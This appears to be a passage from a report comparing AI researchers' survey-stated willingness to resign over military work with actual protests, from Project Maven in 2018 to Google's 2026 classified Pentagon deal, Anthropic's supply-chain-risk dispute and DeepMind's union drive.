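| Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 people in nine countries | January 2026 | Ipsos sample | Support for six military uses of AI | Fully autonomous lethal force least supported in every country |
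| ITIF | 1,976 US adults | February 2026 | Morning Consult online sample | Whether a human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 79% said yes |

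## What technology workers did when employers took military work

Since 2018, technology workers who objected to military contracts have mostly signed letters, and few have publicly resigned. About a dozen people left Google over Project Maven in 2018, while more than 4,000 signed a petition against it. The ratio of resignations to signatures was similar when Google agreed to classified Pentagon work in 2026. In the 2019 survey, by contrast, 45% of the researchers asked about autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

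### Project Maven, KAIST and Microsoft

Project Maven used AI to label objects and people in drone footage, which sped up the analysis. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). By mid-May more than 4,000 had signed, as Common Dreams reported in *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

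Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reports that about a dozen employees resigned. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, while others had broader worries about Google's political decisions and the loss of users' trust.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had roughly 85,000 employees at the time. The signers were about 5% of them, and the dozen who resigned were about 0.014%, or one in 7,000. Most employees did not work on AI, so the share of AI researchers who resigned may have been much higher. If all twelve had come from a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 1.2% of that group would have resigned.

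In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft employees objected to their company's bid for JEDI, but Microsoft bid anyway.

The 2018 protest closest to the survey's question on weapons came from outside the organisation concerned. In April, 50 people signed a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They refused to collaborate with any part of the university. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott achieved its aim, but signatories had to give up only joint work with one university, which is a much smaller sacrifice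 than resigning.

### Why such protests can work

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed the successes to scarce talent and a shared professional culture. Companies could not easily replace AI specialists, some of whom earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little industry experience. Google also depended on the public using its products, so it was more sensitive to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, which relies on large clients. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a similar point about scarcity in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, saying, "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet".

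Researchers shared a culture partly because they attended the same few conferences and published on the same open websites. This culture helped them agree on what they opposed, and their expertise gave them credibility with governments. Belfield compared them to the scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

The scarcity of talent explains the Project Maven case well, but it explains KAIST only in part, because the signatories had no jobs there to leave. Their influence came from shared norms and from the university's need for academic partners. Microsoft is harder to explain, because it competed for the same specialists and its employees also organised, yet it went ahead with its bid. Scarcity gave employees a chance to influence the decision, but it was not enough to overcome managers' determination to win the contract.

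Belfield also identified weaknesses in the workers' position. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements could keep them quiet even after they left. Universities were training many more specialists, who might be easier to replace and less united than the small community of 2018.

### Google drops its pledge and Anthropic keeps its limits

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts and criticizes Hassabis's reasons. Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He also told staff that the principles had not changed. As Turner understood it, the test was now whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objected that a principle has to bind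 a company in advance. He also objected that Google could not weigh the harms of classified uses it would never see, which is particularly hard to answer.

In early 2026 the Pentagon, by then called the Department of War, pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

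Courts have since disagreed about whether Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was legal. A federal judge in California found that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The 27 August ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law.

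On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

Anthropic did not oppose all work on military autonomy. During the dispute, it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

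Google was among the successful entrants in the same contest but withdrew on 11 February, more than two months before the withdrawal became public. Records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Of the company projects covered here, this one came closest to autonomous weapons. The published reports do not show whether employees objected privately.

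### Letters, resignations and a union in 2026

More than 500 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", IBTimes UK reported in *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. They opposed using AI for mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Lee, 2026). The letter concerned weapons much like those in the 2019 survey, but the employees objected to how the military might use a general-purpose model, not to a project to build a weapon.

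OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The customer boycott fits Belfield's argument that companies selling to the public are easier to influence, but OpenAI did not abandon the agreement.

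At Google, Turner tried to stop a similar deal from inside. He thought the company could absorb the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers, but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to one of them, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

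In a letter in late April, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) shows that Google signed the agreement on 27 April, the day the letter reached the press. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", but states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts cited by Nolan consider these limits unenforceable. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

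DeepMind employees in the UK then asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 staff. They wanted an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union, one of the two, reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the request. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) does not give the number of members, and the wider staff had not voted, so the 98% reflects only the views of union members.

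#### The people who left

At least four people, including Turner, publicly left Google over its military work in 2026. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had also resigned over the contracts. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026). The BBC also spoke to employees who were still arranging to leave.

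Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, but did not formally resign until 20 October, almost six months later. A count of resignations taken a few weeks after the deal would have missed her. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes her other reasons for leaving, including Google's cloud contract with Israel and her doubts about whether the company's AI would benefit society.

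Some departures may never become public. Google employees sign lifetime agreements not to disparage the company, and Liguori feared that Google might sue her. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce these agreements against people who criticised it after leaving.

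#### Why Google did not back down again

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. Belfield had listed such tools among the things that helped AI workers act together.

The Pentagon also had more bargaining power than in 2018. By 1 May it had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026), so it could do without any one of them. Its treatment of Anthropic had shown that it could harm a company that refused. In Belfield's account, bargaining power depends on how much each side can harm the other. In 2026 Google's managers had to weigh losing employees against angering the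 government.

The earlier protest still had some effect. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a contract in 2018. Dean and other AI researchers had also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to those concerns, but the officials' reluctance did not prevent the April deal.

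#### The case for defence work

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Its managers could also argue that competitors had accepted the same terms and that refusal carried legal and business risks. Hassabis's argument about democratic values, by contrast, would apply even if no competitor had accepted the terms. Turner replied that a company could support democracies and still restrict particular uses.

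Some employees also saw good reasons to take defence contracts, such as the interesting problems that attracted AI professionals in the CSET survey. People can protest and still support some military uses, as Turner's exception for missile defence shows.

Employees who object may also stay because they hope to influence decisions. Hassabis preferred having a say in decisions to setting up a formal governance board, which he thought would fail under pressure. Turner saw little value in having a say, since the April contract contained no binding limits. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is evidence that internal influence can work, because an internal review appears to have stopped the project.

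### Stated intentions and conduct

Dividing resignations by petition signatures makes it easier to compare the survey with these protests, because the result does not depend on the size of the workforce.

| Case | Petition | Resignation | Resignations per 100 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey, weapons | 45% would sign | 31% would resign or threaten to | 69 |
| 2019 survey, surveillance | 25% would sign | 11% would resign or threaten to | 44 |
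| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 signed | About 12 resigned | 0.3 |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | 600 to 1,000 signed | At least 4 resigned | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The survey's surveillance question is the closer match for Project Maven, which analysed drone video. To match the survey's ratio, more than 1,700 of the Maven signers would have had to resign or threaten to. The number of known resignations is so much lower that undercounting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Many people who say they would resign or threaten to probably do neither.

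The difference still does not measure how many of the 31% would have done what they said. Some of them may have meant only to threaten to resign, and a private threat usually leaves no record. Turner, for example, hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. Turner doubts that Dean did this, but an outsider can't be sure. A successful threat is even harder to detect, because the employer drops the project and nobody leaves. Google gave up Project Maven within about three months of the first publicity, so employees who saw resignation as a last resort never had to decide whether to resign.

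The work also differed, since the 31% figure concerned autonomous weapons. Project Maven analysed images, JEDI was a cloud computing contract, and the 2026 agreements covered general-purpose models with many possible uses. An employee might have resigned over a weapons project but tolerated these contracts.

The survey also sampled a different group of people, authors from two research conferences, while the Google letters were open to employees in many kinds of jobs. People with strong objections may already have avoided employers with military contracts, which would leave fewer employees likely to resign. DeepMind may instead have attracted people who opposed military work, because Google bought the laboratory in 2014 after promising that its AI would never serve military purposes. Yet few DeepMind employees publicly resigned in 2026, even though Google kept the contract.

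Quiet departures may be more common than these counts suggest. Belfield cites a small 2019 survey of UK technology workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Respondents were recalling past actions rather than predicting what they would do. But the 16% includes departures over any such product at any point in a career, so the share who had left over military work must have been smaller unless every case was military.

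In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and other senior Google researchers pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They were all still at Google when Turner published his essay in July 2026, and he argued that staying was hard to reconcile with the pledge. The signers had not promised to resign, however, and a contract that doesn't rule out autonomous weapons is different from a project to build them. Dean left in August to found a company. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.
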